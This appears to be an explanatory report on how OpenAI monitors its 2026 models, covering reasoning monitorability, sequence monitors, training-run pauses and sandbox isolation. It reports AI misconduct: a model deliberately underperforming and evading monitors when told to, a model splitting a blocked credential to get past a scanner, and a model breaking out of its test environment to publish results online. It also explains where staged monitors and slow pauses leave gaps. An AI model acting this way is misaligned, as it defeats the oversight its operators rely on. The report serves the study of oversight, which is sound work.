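The reasoning of OpenAI's newest large model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The accompanying model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

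OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and with instructions to evade the monitors. When told to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

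OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. If the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. In its work on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI had warned that evaluations could overestimate a system's safety if agents can reshape their reasoning when they know that someone is monitoring them. A comparison based only on actions and their effects would avoid this problem.

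*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the results, predicts that this kind of monitoring will very probably be inadequate for its present purpose within a year. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning without writing it down. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

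### Monitoring sequences of actions

A monitor can also compare an action with the ones before it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company needed such a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner at the proposed-action hook blocked an action because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into parts that the scanner did not recognise. Each step looked acceptable, but the sequence bypassed the restriction because the scanner kept no record of what it had just blocked.

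OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions better, since it had followed them less reliably late in long sessions.

OpenAI tested the monitor by repeating a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the first weeks after restoring access. Because the tests used known failures and OpenAI published no detection rates, they provide only limited evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of misconduct.

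### Monitoring and pausing training runs

Training runs need monitoring too, because a model in training may already have access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes changes after a security incident involving the company's agents. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, and some training and evaluation runs with tools were not monitored. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, monitoring covers all tool use, including by customers.

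The system works in stages, starting with classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. If they flag something suspicious, automated investigators with more computing power examine the actions, the reasoning and the whole sequence. In an example with invented numbers, one million sessions include 10 harmful ones, and each stage catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and passes on 1% of the harmless ones.

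| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the classifiers | 9 | about 10,000 |
| After the investigators | about 8 | about 100 |

The second stage, which needs more computing power, examines only 1% of the sessions, and people receive about 108 alarms instead of 10,000. However, the investigators never receive a session that the classifiers have passed as harmless, so the misses from both stages add up, and together the stages catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful sessions. The first stage does not depend on the models' written reasoning, so it could still work if they write down less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored sessions.

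OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they have to pause the activity. Activity in Dapr also stops when an approval request goes unanswered.

Up to an hour may therefore pass before the activity stops. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a weakness in its isolated test environment and publish its results on an outside website. A pause this slow might interrupt a long search for a weakness, but it would come too late to stop the command that exploits it.

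The environment therefore has to limit the damage. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code. It also separates high-risk work from the internet so that breaking into one component is not enough to get out. These barriers apply at the executed-action hook. They work without detecting harmful intent, but only as long as the model finds no gap in them. OpenAI has its own models continuously attack the barriers to find such gaps first.

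The company also slowed its training. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the test environments and extended the monitoring. Many runs with Astra stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. On 18 August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

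A pause of this kind stops new actions and learning updates together, so it works even if nobody yet knows which hook failed. AutoRL, by contrast, needs a diagnosis before it can correct a run in progress. But a pause does not change what the model has already learned. If training has rewarded misconduct, the model will still have the same tendencies when the run resumes, unless the engineers return to an earlier checkpoint or train those tendencies away.
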